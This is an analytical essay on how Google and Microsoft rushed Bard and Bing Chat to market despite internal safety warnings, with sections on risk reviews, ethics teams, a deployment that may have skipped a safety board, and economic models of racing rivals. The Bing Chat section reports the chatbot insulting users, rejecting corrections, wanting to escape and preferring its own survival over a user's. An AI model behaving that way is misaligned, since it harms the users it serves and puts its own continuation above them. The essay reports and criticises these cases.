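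Another employee asked why Google wanted the first big use of such a model to be search, which is about finding true information. Krawczyk replied, "Bard is not search," and described it as a creative companion, but admitted, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." Calling Bard a companion would not make its answers to those users' factual questions more accurate. The distinction was convenient for Google, though, because its plans had set a higher standard of accuracy for chatbot search than for its other AI products. None of the accounts specifies which standard Google applied to Bard.

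### What employees said before the launch

The best-known warning came in February, when an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Insurance Journal reports that nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, many of whom agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

Nearly 7,000 views is a lot for one message, but Bloomberg did not count how many of those who saw the note agreed with it. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees, so fewer than 4% of them saw it. Employees were also comparing Bard with ChatGPT, and some of the scorn may have been embarrassment at a weak product rather than concern that it was dangerous.

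Shortly before Bard's launch on 21 March, Google asked its employees to try it, and one of them called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Tests are meant to find such faults before the public does, and with 80,000 testers some alarming results were inevitable. Google said that it had added guardrails, but it published nothing that would let anyone check whether it had fixed those particular answers before the launch.

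Google's safety and ethics staff also told Bloomberg that they had lost the power to object. Current and former workers said that Google had told these staff not to get in the way of the generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

### The March risk evaluation

In March, members of Gennai's group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. The two investigations published in April both report that the reviewers thought Bard was not ready and that Google launched it anyway. They give different accounts of what Gennai did between the evaluation and the launch, and she disputes both accounts.

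| | *New York Times* | Bloomberg | Gennai |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers wrote | Two reviewers recommended blocking the release | Members of her team stated that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm | Reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed |
| What Gennai did | Took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | Overruled the evaluation | Corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks and passed the analysis upwards |
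| Who decided to launch | Not specified | Gennai overruled her team, and the launch followed | A group of senior leaders in product, research and business |
| Basis | Two people familiar with the process | "People familiar with the matter" | An email to the *Times* and a statement to Bloomberg |

The three versions contradict each other less than they seem to, because Gennai could have both deleted the recommendation and added risks to the list. In her email to the *Times*, as Communications Today reproduces it, she wrote that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. If she believed that, she would have seen removing their recommendation as a procedural correction.

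Her critics said her changes made the risks look milder, while she said she added risks and corrected mistakes. Both could be true if she listed more risks but described them as less severe. Neither article printed the evaluation before or after her changes, and without both versions we can't tell whether she made the risks look less serious.

It is also unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If Gennai removed the recommendation and nobody told the leaders separately, they decided without a fact they would surely have wanted. The group she described closely matches the Advanced Technology Review Council. If it was the council, these were the same executives Walker had told in December that releasing AI was the company's priority.

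Passing a hard case to senior executives was normal at Google, but taking away the reviewers' vote appears not to have been, since Google described a process in which they could approve or reject a product. If the reviewers had no role in approving or blocking Bard, then no team with such a role recommended against the launch, and Google's reply to *Wired* is true even if the *Times* is right in every detail.

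Both investigations are well sourced, though not perfectly. The *Times* relied on internal documents and 15 current and former employees, but these covered both Microsoft and Google, so fewer than 15 people knew about Bard. According to Insurance Journal, Bloomberg relied on internal documents and 18 current and former Google workers. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so the total number of sources may be less than 33. Some had left Google after disputes over ethics and had reason to think badly of it. The main account still looks reliable because Gennai responded to both outlets and, in the replies they printed, did not deny that her reviewers had opposed the launch.

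### How good is Google's defence?

Google argued that it had released Bard carefully. It admitted users from a waiting list in two countries, called Bard an experiment, filtered hate speech and plainly harmful content, and warned users about errors. It also told the *Times* that it had made Bard a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, objections inside Google made the launch smaller.

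Limiting access to Bard reduced the damage a fault could do, because it would reach thousands of people rather than Google's billions of users. The company could also watch what went wrong before it let more people in. Pichai told employees on launch day that "Things will go wrong". He also said, according to The Decoder, that Google had started with a "lightweight and efficient version" of LaMDA in order to proceed cautiously and learn what people would ask. A small model is also cheaper to run, according to the same article. But in May, only seven weeks after the launch, Google opened Bard in about 180 countries and territories.

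The "experiment" label deserves less credit than the waiting list. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders chose it around the time of the code red because they thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of something called an experiment. Pichai was already using the word in February, when he announced an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023), so the label cannot have been a response to the March evaluation. It should have warned users to be careful, but it also made it easier for Google to be less careful itself. By Gennai's account, the label was the reason her reviewers could not recommend for or against the launch.

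Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard in March found it tamer than Bing, according to Fortune (2023), and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that Microsoft's chatbot had shown other journalists. But Google's own analysis the previous winter had found its tools worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content, based on figures OpenAI reported. Neither one reporter's conversation nor a comparison that relies on a rival's figures is conclusive. Bard may well have been the safest of the three, but being safer than Bing was a much lower standard than the one Google had applied to LaMDA.

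Pichai's later explanations support the view that Google changed its standard for release more than it changed the product. He said in 2025 that Google's chatbot had not reached a level where people would have been comfortable with Google releasing it, and that Google would otherwise have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (ABP Live, *ChatGPT Triggered A 'Code Red' At Google*; Infobae, *Sundar Pichai lo admite*, 2026). When ChatGPT succeeded, he felt that "the window had shifted".

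Pichai said on a podcast with John Collison that the model had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said it still gave answers that might be dangerous or inconsistent.

Nick Fox, a senior Google executive who works on search, recalled being surprised by how inaccurate ChatGPT was and how readily people took to it anyway. He told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that he still did not think Google should have abandoned caution to launch first. Both men were speaking after Google had recovered its position, when explaining its delay as patience was flattering, but neither claimed that Google had solved the problem of false answers between December and March.

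At the 2023 antitrust trial over Google's search business, the US Justice Department argued that Google had been well ahead in this technology and had held it back for fear of losing its monopoly, according to Fortune (2023). On this theory, Google could launch Bard so quickly only because it already had the product. That is partly right, since LaMDA did exist. But if Google had been hiding a finished chatbot, Bard should have been better. Pichai compared it to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and Google's own reviewers thought it wasn't ready.

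### What harm did Bard do?

Bard gave the public false and embarrassing answers. On its first day, a security researcher asked it about the Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's advertising business. Its answer sided with the government and expressed hope that the court would break up Google's monopoly. This was embarrassing for Google but hurt nobody.

Bard's later errors caused harm. In November 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised for false allegations against large consulting firms in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. One of the academics had taken the allegations from Bard. The next month Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, told a federal court that he had unknowingly given his own lawyer fictitious legal cases from Bard, which then appeared in a court filing. He said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine". Krawczyk had predicted this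 kind of use in March. Google had upgraded the model by the time of these errors, so the risk outlasted the launch, and an extra month of tests might not have prevented them.

Neither April investigation identified a member of the public injured by Bard, and Bard's dangerous advice on flying and diving came from internal tests. Gennai's group had also worried that people might become emotionally attached to chatbots or use them for mass harassment, but the reports did not link Bard to either. Harm from a bad answer would be hard to trace, because the person who acted on it may never learn where the mistake came from. The lack of known injuries is mild evidence in Google's favour, but it does not show that the reviewers were wrong to call Bard unready, since they were judging a risk and not predicting a particular accident.

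### Why the European Union got Bard later

When Google opened Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023, it left out the European Union. It planned to launch there in June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's use of personal data in the EU, objected that it had not seen a data protection impact assessment. EU law requires companies to write one before using personal data in ways that are likely to put people's rights at high risk. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and more control over their data, and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July. It also agreed to report to the regulator after three months.

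The regulator delayed the planned launch by about a month, which Google's own reviewers had failed to do in March. Google had the same wealth and rivals in Europe as elsewhere, but it could not remove the regulator's objection from a document or decide that Bard was exempt as an experiment. However, the objection was about personal data, and Bard could still make things up when it launched there. Having a data-protection law was also not enough to cause a delay. The UK had kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, and people there had been able to sign up for Bard since March.

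## What did Microsoft do in order to release Bing Chat first?

Microsoft released Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, although some of its employees had argued against putting a chatbot into a search engine. OpenAI, which supplied the model, reportedly also advised Microsoft to slow down. Microsoft had taken several steps towards the launch before ChatGPT came out, so its decision is harder than Google's to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT.

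### A rich company with a small search engine

Bing was such a small part of Microsoft's business that the company could attack Google in search at little risk. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* concluded that Microsoft had "almost nothing to lose and a lot to gain", partly because expensive chatbot answers could reduce Google's margins. Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know "we made them dance".

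Microsoft got the technology for Bing Chat by investing in OpenAI, with $1bn in 2019 and, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, $10bn more in 2023. The second investment was about 11% of Microsoft's operating income for that fiscal year. The partnership gave Microsoft early access to OpenAI's models, and its own researchers had apparently built nothing as good. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* repeats a story from The Information in which Nadella, in December 2022, compared OpenAI's team of 250 people with Microsoft's 1,500. He thought the smaller team was ahead and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?"

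Financial slack helped Microsoft launch early, because a company short of cash could not have made these investments. Microsoft could also have afforded a long delay, but its wealth didn't make it prefer waiting to getting ahead of Google.

### The checks Microsoft had built

Before Bing Chat, Microsoft had already seen a chatbot go badly wrong. In 2016 it released one called Tay on Twitter, then took it offline in less than 24 hours, according to Semafor, after Tay posted racist and sexist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalyst and that the company "had to go solve all of these problems" to avoid repeating the mistake.

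The company did set up substantial safeguards afterwards. In 2018 it created an AI Red Team, whose experts attack Microsoft's own systems to find faults. Its Office of Responsible AI, run by Natasha Crampton, wrote company-wide policies and in 2022 published a 27-page document on how to apply them to products.

Microsoft also shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI for the most powerful models. Microsoft (2023) described the board's process, which the two companies set up in 2021, in a paper for the British government before its AI safety summit. The companies agreed on levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which a model needed a review before it was first released or built into a product. Their staff then prepared a file for the board on the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them.

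After the board reviewed a model, Microsoft separately reviewed the safety of the product that used it. This makes sense because a product adds things such as filters and standing instructions, which can remove some of the model's faults.

On paper, this was stricter than Google's system in one respect, because people from two companies had to review a model. OpenAI had trained the models and might notice faults that an eager customer would overlook. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models in its products, so neither company was impartial.

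Insiders thought less of the checks than Microsoft did. Five current and former employees told the *New York Times* that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the Office of Responsible AI's guidelines, according to the investigation that Communications Today republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. A procedure that examined mostly safe models would also cause few delays, so the test is what Microsoft did when it had something risky and wanted to move fast.

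### Early warnings and Nadella's push

Around May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society.

These were predictions about society, such as that chatbots would erode critical thinking, and Microsoft could not have settled them with any amount of testing before launch. Some employees objected more specifically that a search engine is a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong. Microsoft could test that claim, and people who use a search engine to find facts are the most likely to be misled.

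Three people involved told the *Times* that the ethics experts working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems and got no answer, although transparency is one of Microsoft's official principles. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the training data. Both accounts can be true if the ethics experts were not among those people, but in that case they were judging a system without knowing what data it was trained on.

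Nadella saw OpenAI's newest model that summer. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters, and was astonished that it worked. "Then I said, 'God, this thing,'" he recalled the following February. He decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt it.

Translating Rumi is a good test of what a model can do, but it reveals very little about whether the model will invent facts or insult people. Nadella surely had more to go on than one poem, but it's telling that he remembered this moment as the turning point, because a model's abilities are much easier to see in a five-minute demonstration than its rare faults.

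### Microsoft breaks up an ethics team

In October 2022 Microsoft began to dismantle Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams. The team trained product leaders and advised them on how to design and build responsibly. Microsoft moved all but a few of the team's members to other groups, according to four people familiar with the team.

Moving ethicists into other groups may be a reasonable decision. An ethicist who sits with the engineers every day hears about problems earlier than one in a central office, and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. But they may also report to a manager whose launch their objections could delay. Communications Today does not report where the transferred employees went or whether they kept doing ethics work, so it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

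The handful of people who remained after Microsoft shrank their team joined the Bing team's daily meetings as it raced to launch the chatbot. In December, soon after the cuts, John Montgomery, an AI executive, assured them by email that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help".

### The complaints from India

In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release and nearly eleven weeks before Bing Chat's, someone in India posted a complaint about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. When the user said they might report the chatbot's rudeness, it responded with insults, including "You are irrelevant and doomed" and "You are alone and powerless".

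Sydney also got facts wrong and rejected corrections. It disputed that Elon Musk had taken over Twitter, and when the user cited one of Musk's own posts, it called the post a hoax. A second user, who had access from the second week of December until early January, reported that it said "You are wrong, and I am right" and much else like it. Another forum post said that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

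The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know what Sydney was and asked whether the complaint was about Bing. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping company Nomic, found the complaint about three months later, in February 2023. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, cautions that Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, though they closely resembled what American users were seeing by then. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing but didn't comment on the exchange.

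The Decoder claimed in a headline that Microsoft knew about Sydney's problems before releasing Bing Chat. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, denied this, tweeting that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Parakhin may well have been telling the truth about what he knew. Two or three forum posts are easy to miss in a company of Microsoft's size, and we can't say whether such replies were common without knowing how many people used Sydney. But the reason to test a chatbot on real people is to learn how it behaves with them. If the complaints never reached the people deciding whether to launch, Microsoft exposed users in India to the chatbot's faults and lost much of the benefit of the test.

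### Did the safety board approve the India test?

In June 2024, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times*, in an article carried by NZ Herald, that Microsoft had begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March 2023. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft never got the Deployment Safety Board's approval for the test. He added that the board found out through reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

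Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this at the time, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the accusation little weight, noting that it was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo was also repeating what colleagues had told him, so in 2024 the accusation was a second-hand claim that Microsoft flatly denied.

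In May 2026 another former OpenAI employee, Rosie Campbell, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on its AGI readiness team (which studied the risks of AI that can match people at most tasks) and left in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it.

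Campbell said that the model itself posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". According to TechCrunch, the deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman briefly in November 2023.

Campbell's account is probably right. Lawyers for Musk, who owned a rival AI company, called her as a witness, but she was speaking in court under cross-examination and volunteered a point that weakened the accusation. Microsoft's statement that it began testing in 2020 with earlier models doesn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4. However, TechCrunch doesn't report how Campbell knew about the deployment, so she and Kokotajlo may have relied on the same colleagues.

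Both versions are awkward for Microsoft. If the test used GPT-4, the company skipped a check it had helped design, and the complaints from India may have been about a model closely related to the one it was about to launch. If the test used only older models, Microsoft did not break the board's rules, but it had learned less about the new model from two years of testing than its later statements suggest.

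Campbell's testimony is easy to confuse with another dispute at the same trial, which is about OpenAI's conduct and Altman's honesty and has no bearing on what Microsoft did in India. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, describes testimony that appears to concern the same release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board.

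### OpenAI's advice to slow down

OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training because it might give users strange responses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead with the integration. When TheWrap asked about the warning, a spokesperson said that Microsoft "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation".

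There are reasons to be careful with this story. It came out only after Bing Chat had misbehaved, when OpenAI stood to benefit from seeming to have foreseen the problem. OpenAI also both supplied Microsoft and competed with it for users through ChatGPT. And OpenAI had itself launched ChatGPT quickly enough to surprise Microsoft employees.

But the warning was about a specific fault, which users found within days. OpenAI also knew GPT-4 better than Microsoft did and was best placed to judge whether it was ready. If the *Journal* is right, OpenAI thought the model needed more work.

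Microsoft could easily afford a few more weeks of training, but waiting would have reduced its chance of beating Google. Google still announced Bard the day before Bing Chat launched.

It's unclear what part the Deployment Safety Board played at this stage. Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4, but the company's paper doesn't give the date or the result. OpenAI had people on this joint board, which was meant to review models before release, but the *Journal* describes only a warning that Microsoft was free to ignore. OpenAI either had no power to stop the launch or chose not to use it.

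### How Bing Chat behaved in February

Within days of the launch, people with access to the preview were publishing hostile and bizarre conversations with the chatbot. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, which put the exchange on its front page. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. In another conversation, it wrote that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

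These messages show that Microsoft had poor control over what Bing Chat might write to a customer. They are not good evidence that Bing Chat wanted anything, since a language model only produces likely text. Roose, a technology columnist who knew he was talking to a language model, said the conversation left him "deeply unsettled". It might have upset a lonely or confused person much more.

Microsoft quickly capped the number of exchanges people could have with the chatbot, and Bing stopped answering questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, wrote on 21 February that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". He acknowledged that his team still had work to do on inaccurate and offensive answers.

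The bad publicity did Microsoft little commercial harm. Engadget reports that Bing's traffic rose by 15% early on and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. The chatbot's strange conversations may have drawn some of these users, since they made Bing a subject of general interest for the first time in years. By contrast, Alphabet's shares fell sharply that same month after Bard's error about the telescope.

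### What the safeguards caught and missed

Microsoft said in its defence that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly, released it gradually and corrected it quickly. Brad Smith, its president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Crampton told the *Times* that six years of work on AI and ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully".

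According to Microsoft's paper for the British government, experts worked with OpenAI to attack the model, and others attacked the finished chatbot in "numerous rounds" before the preview. Another group used it in ordinary ways to find problems that could arise without ill intent. The company then measured how often the chatbot produced harmful content or statements its sources did not support, and added filters that could block a reply before the user saw it.

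These precautions were considerable, and the filters may have stopped many bad replies that nobody heard about. But two groups of testers, one covering malicious use and the other ordinary use, apparently either missed behaviour that users in India had already encountered or found it and did not get it fixed. Microsoft has not published the testers' findings from before the launch, so we can't tell which.

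Microsoft linked the chatbot to Bing's search results to make its answers more accurate. It calls an answer "grounded" if someone can verify its claims against the source text, and "ungrounded" if they can't, even if the answer is true. It also showed references so that users could check the answers themselves. These are sensible precautions against invented facts, but they do much less about hostility, because "You are irrelevant and doomed" contains no claim that anyone could look up. Most of what embarrassed Microsoft in February was hostility of this kind.

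Microsoft lists the limit on exchanges among the steps it took to manage risk, and the limit seems to have helped, but the company imposed it only after journalists had published the conversations. The limit was easy to add because it required no retraining. Microsoft deserves credit for adding it within two weeks of the launch, but could presumably have done so before the launch if someone had noticed that long conversations were going wrong.

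Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, his colleague Yusuf Mehdi similarly told Axios, "You have to get it out and test it with people."

They have a point that a few hundred testers cannot anticipate everything a million users will type, and that testing in an office differs from use at home. But Microsoft had already released its chatbot to people in India as a test, and they had discovered the problem. If public tests are the only way to find such faults, a company that relies on them has all the more reason to read the complaints before expanding the test to another country.

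The gradual release is the strongest part of Microsoft's defence. Microsoft put most people on a waiting list, so only a limited number of users saw the chatbot's worst behaviour, and it fixed some of the problems before giving more people access. But Semafor points out that Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there. Hardly anyone knew about the complaints from that test, so people who joined the preview could not take them into account.

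### The end of Ethics and Society

The remaining members of the Ethics and Society team kept documenting their concerns after the launch. They worried that users could become too dependent on Bing Chat and that wrong answers would mislead them. They also thought some people might believe the chatbot was human, since it called itself "I" and used emojis.

Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March, about five weeks after the launch. The tech newsletter Platformer broke the news, and the *Times* included it in its investigation. Crampton said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics across the company, and nobody seems to have disputed that. The layoff came too late to affect the decision to launch in February, and it may just have been part of the 10,000 job cuts Microsoft had announced in January.

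Saving money is a weak excuse for the layoffs, because the salaries of a handful of people could not have made a noticeable difference to Microsoft's profits. The company kept spending heavily on AI while it dismissed people whose job was to point out what might go wrong with it. Even with hundreds of other ethics staff, Microsoft could lose something by dismissing the ones who had attended the Bing team's meetings and had just listed problems with the product.

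Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant quoted by Semafor, thought it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect companies like Microsoft to make great financial sacrifices that the law doesn't require, and he wanted new laws instead. He may be right about laws, but Microsoft's managers were unwilling to delay Bing Chat even though the sacrifice would have been small.

### Which steps came before ChatGPT?

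Google's "code red" was a panicked reaction to ChatGPT, but the dates don't support the same account of Bing Chat.

| Date | What happened | Timing relative to ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chat feature in India | About two years before |
| Around May 2022 | Employees put their concerns in writing | About six months before |
| Summer 2022 | Nadella pushes every product team to adopt OpenAI's technology | Several months before |
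| October 2022 | Microsoft moves most of the Ethics and Society team to other groups | One to two months before |
| 23 November 2022 | A user in India complains about Sydney's insults | Seven days before |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI reportedly advises Microsoft to slow down | At least a month after |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat | 69 days after |
| Mid-March 2023 | Microsoft lays off the rest of the Ethics and Society team | About three and a half months after |

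Nadella wanted OpenAI's technology in every product, and Microsoft broke up the ethics team, before ChatGPT succeeded, so ChatGPT's success cannot explain either. It also can't explain why Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, if Campbell and Kokotajlo are right that this happened in 2022 and the test began before December.

Microsoft might have foreseen something like ChatGPT, because it was OpenAI's main partner and knew how good the models were getting. It could have been preparing for a race before it started. But it would have expected to race Google, which was still keeping LaMDA from the public and had given little sign that it would release it.

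ChatGPT may have made Microsoft go faster, because it gave Google a reason to release a chatbot too, and Microsoft's head start might soon disappear. By March, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace was warning colleagues by email against worrying about "things that can be fixed later". But none of these accounts gives the launch date Microsoft had planned before ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether it launched a week or half a year earlier than it would have otherwise.

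Not all of the earlier steps count as cutting corners. Nadella was entitled to be enthusiastic about a new technology, and reorganising an ethics team doesn't necessarily mean skipping any checks. The clearest case of it is the India deployment, and even there Campbell thought the immediate risk was small. The decisions that look worst came after ChatGPT, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat despite OpenAI's warning and the complaints from India.

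Microsoft's early steps count against even the weaker form of the slack view, which says that a rich company is careful as long as no rival threatens it. In the summer of 2022, no chatbot threatened Microsoft's small search business, but the company hurried anyway because it saw a chance to take customers from Google.

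## Why would a very profitable firm hurry?

Google held back its chatbots until someone threatened its search business, then hurried to launch, though it was very rich throughout. Microsoft was also very rich, and it hurried before anyone threatened it. In economists' explanation, a firm deciding whether to launch a product compares the profit it expects if it does with the profit it expects if it doesn't. Money the firm already has is the same in either case, so it doesn't affect the decision.

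Economists developed this argument to explain who has the most reason to invent something. It needs some adapting before it can be applied to releasing a half-tested chatbot.

### The monopolist that replaces itself

In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist or a competitive industry offers the bigger reward for an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards, it gains only P′ − P, because it gives up the old profit to earn the new one.

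Now suppose that the industry consists of competing firms that earn no profit, and that an inventor can charge them for using the discovery. If the discovery makes the old method worthless, the inventor collects all of P′. That is P more than the monopolist would gain, so the more the monopolist already earns, the weaker its incentive is by comparison. Arrow proved that the monopolist also gains less than the inventor from smaller improvements, because it sells fewer units than a competitive industry would, so it saves money on fewer units.

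Economists call this the replacement effect. It fits Google before ChatGPT fairly well, since a chatbot that gives a cookie recipe replaces a page of links and the advertisements beside them.

Arrow's argument doesn't fit perfectly, because a chatbot is a new product, not a cheaper way to make an old one. Richard Gilbert's survey of this research (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*) explains that a monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new products to different customers and earn more than a newcomer selling only the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's ranking. Google might have profited from running LaMDA beside its search engine, but it would have needed a way to make money from conversations.

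Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He wrote that a monopolist unable to keep out newcomers with their own inventions should count as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". By that test, his argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate no longer applied to Google by December 2022. It may have stopped applying earlier without Google noticing.

### When a rival can enter

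Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed the case Arrow had left out. In their 1982 model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more is certain to win it. If the monopolist wins, it keeps the newcomer out and earns a profit of M. If the newcomer wins, the former monopolist earns I and the newcomer earns E.

The monopolist will pay up to M − I for the patent, and the newcomer, who otherwise earns nothing, will pay up to E. The monopolist therefore outbids the newcomer when

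M − I > E, or equivalently M > I + E.

A monopolist will usually pay more to keep a rival out than the rival will pay to get in, because two competing firms cut their prices and so earn less between them than a monopolist would. If the monopolist earns 100 alone and 60 after a rival enters, and the rival would earn 20, the monopolist will pay up to 40 to keep the rival out and the rival will pay only up to 20 to get in. The two would bid the same for a new technology that made the old one worthless, because the winner would then have the whole market.

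A firm with a lot to lose may spend money to keep an invention off the market. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that a monopolist in this model may buy patents that it neither uses nor licenses, as long as they cost less than the profit they protect. Google did not have this option because it had published the transformer design in 2017. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he saw what the design could do for the company "literally the next day", according to MacKenzie (2025) in *The Future of Search*.

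Bard couldn't keep OpenAI out of the market, as a patent might have. At best, it could keep some of Google's users from leaving. Gilbert and Newbery's result about who wins the auction therefore doesn't carry over to 2023, but their way of comparing profits does. Once a rival can enter, a monopolist should compare the profit from launching with the smaller profit it will earn if it does nothing, not with its current profit.

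Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that outspending rivals improves a firm's chance of winning a research race but doesn't guarantee it. In her model in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. It keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, so it gains less from an early success. Gilbert accepts this for inventions that make the old product worthless. But if the old product remains a close substitute, he finds plausible cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

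Reinganum's objection helps explain why Google was in no hurry to turn LaMDA into a product from 2020 to 2022 more than it explains the rush that followed. By December 2022, most of the uncertainty was gone. Google had a chatbot, OpenAI had a popular one, and Google was deciding when to release its own.

The firm had to decide without knowing what its rivals would do next. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht studied an incumbent that doesn't know how cheaply its challenger can invest. Even a small chance of being beaten can lead such a firm to invest too early.

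### A worked example

A hypothetical firm earns 100 a year. Launching a chatbot now would add 3 to its profit, but the chatbot isn't ready, and an early launch carries an expected loss of 8 (for example, a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that costs 80). If the firm has no rival, it waits, because launching would lower its expected profit to 100 + 3 − 8 = 95.

Then a rival appears. If the firm waits, it loses customers and earns 60. If it launches, it keeps more of them and earns 85, minus the same expected loss of 8, or 77. The firm now does better by launching, even though the chatbot is no more ready than before.

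| Situation | Wait | Launch early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 95 | Wait, by 5 |
| Rival | 60 | 77 | Launch, by 17 |
| No rival, 500 in the bank | 600 | 595 | Wait, by 5 |
| Rival, 500 in the bank | 560 | 577 | Launch, by 17 |
| Rival, profits doubled | 120 | 162 | Launch, by 42 |

Having 500 in the bank changes neither decision, but doubling the profits at stake makes hurrying more attractive. The last row keeps the expected loss at 8, which is probably too low, since a bigger firm is likely to have a bigger reputation to damage. Even if the loss doubles to 16, the firm gains 34 by launching, twice as much as before.

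Google's managers did not know whether ChatGPT would hurt the company, so suppose they put the probability of a real threat at q. Waiting is then worth 100 − 40q on average, and launching is worth 95 − 18q. Launching is worth more when q exceeds 5/22, or about 23%, so a manager who thinks the threat is probably not real can still have good commercial reasons to launch.

The expected loss of 8 covers only the firm's own losses. If a user loses his savings because of a false answer, that affects the calculation only if he sues, complains publicly or stops using the product. Even if the damage to other people were 50, the firm's best choice would be the same.

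Even a threatened firm should run tests that reduce its expected loss by more than the delay costs. Suppose one more month of testing cuts the expected loss from 8 to 4 and costs the firm 2 in lost customers. The firm should take the extra month. If the month costs 6, it shouldn't. A rival makes delay more costly, so the firm should first drop slow tests that reduce the expected loss only modestly.

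### When wealth would change the answer

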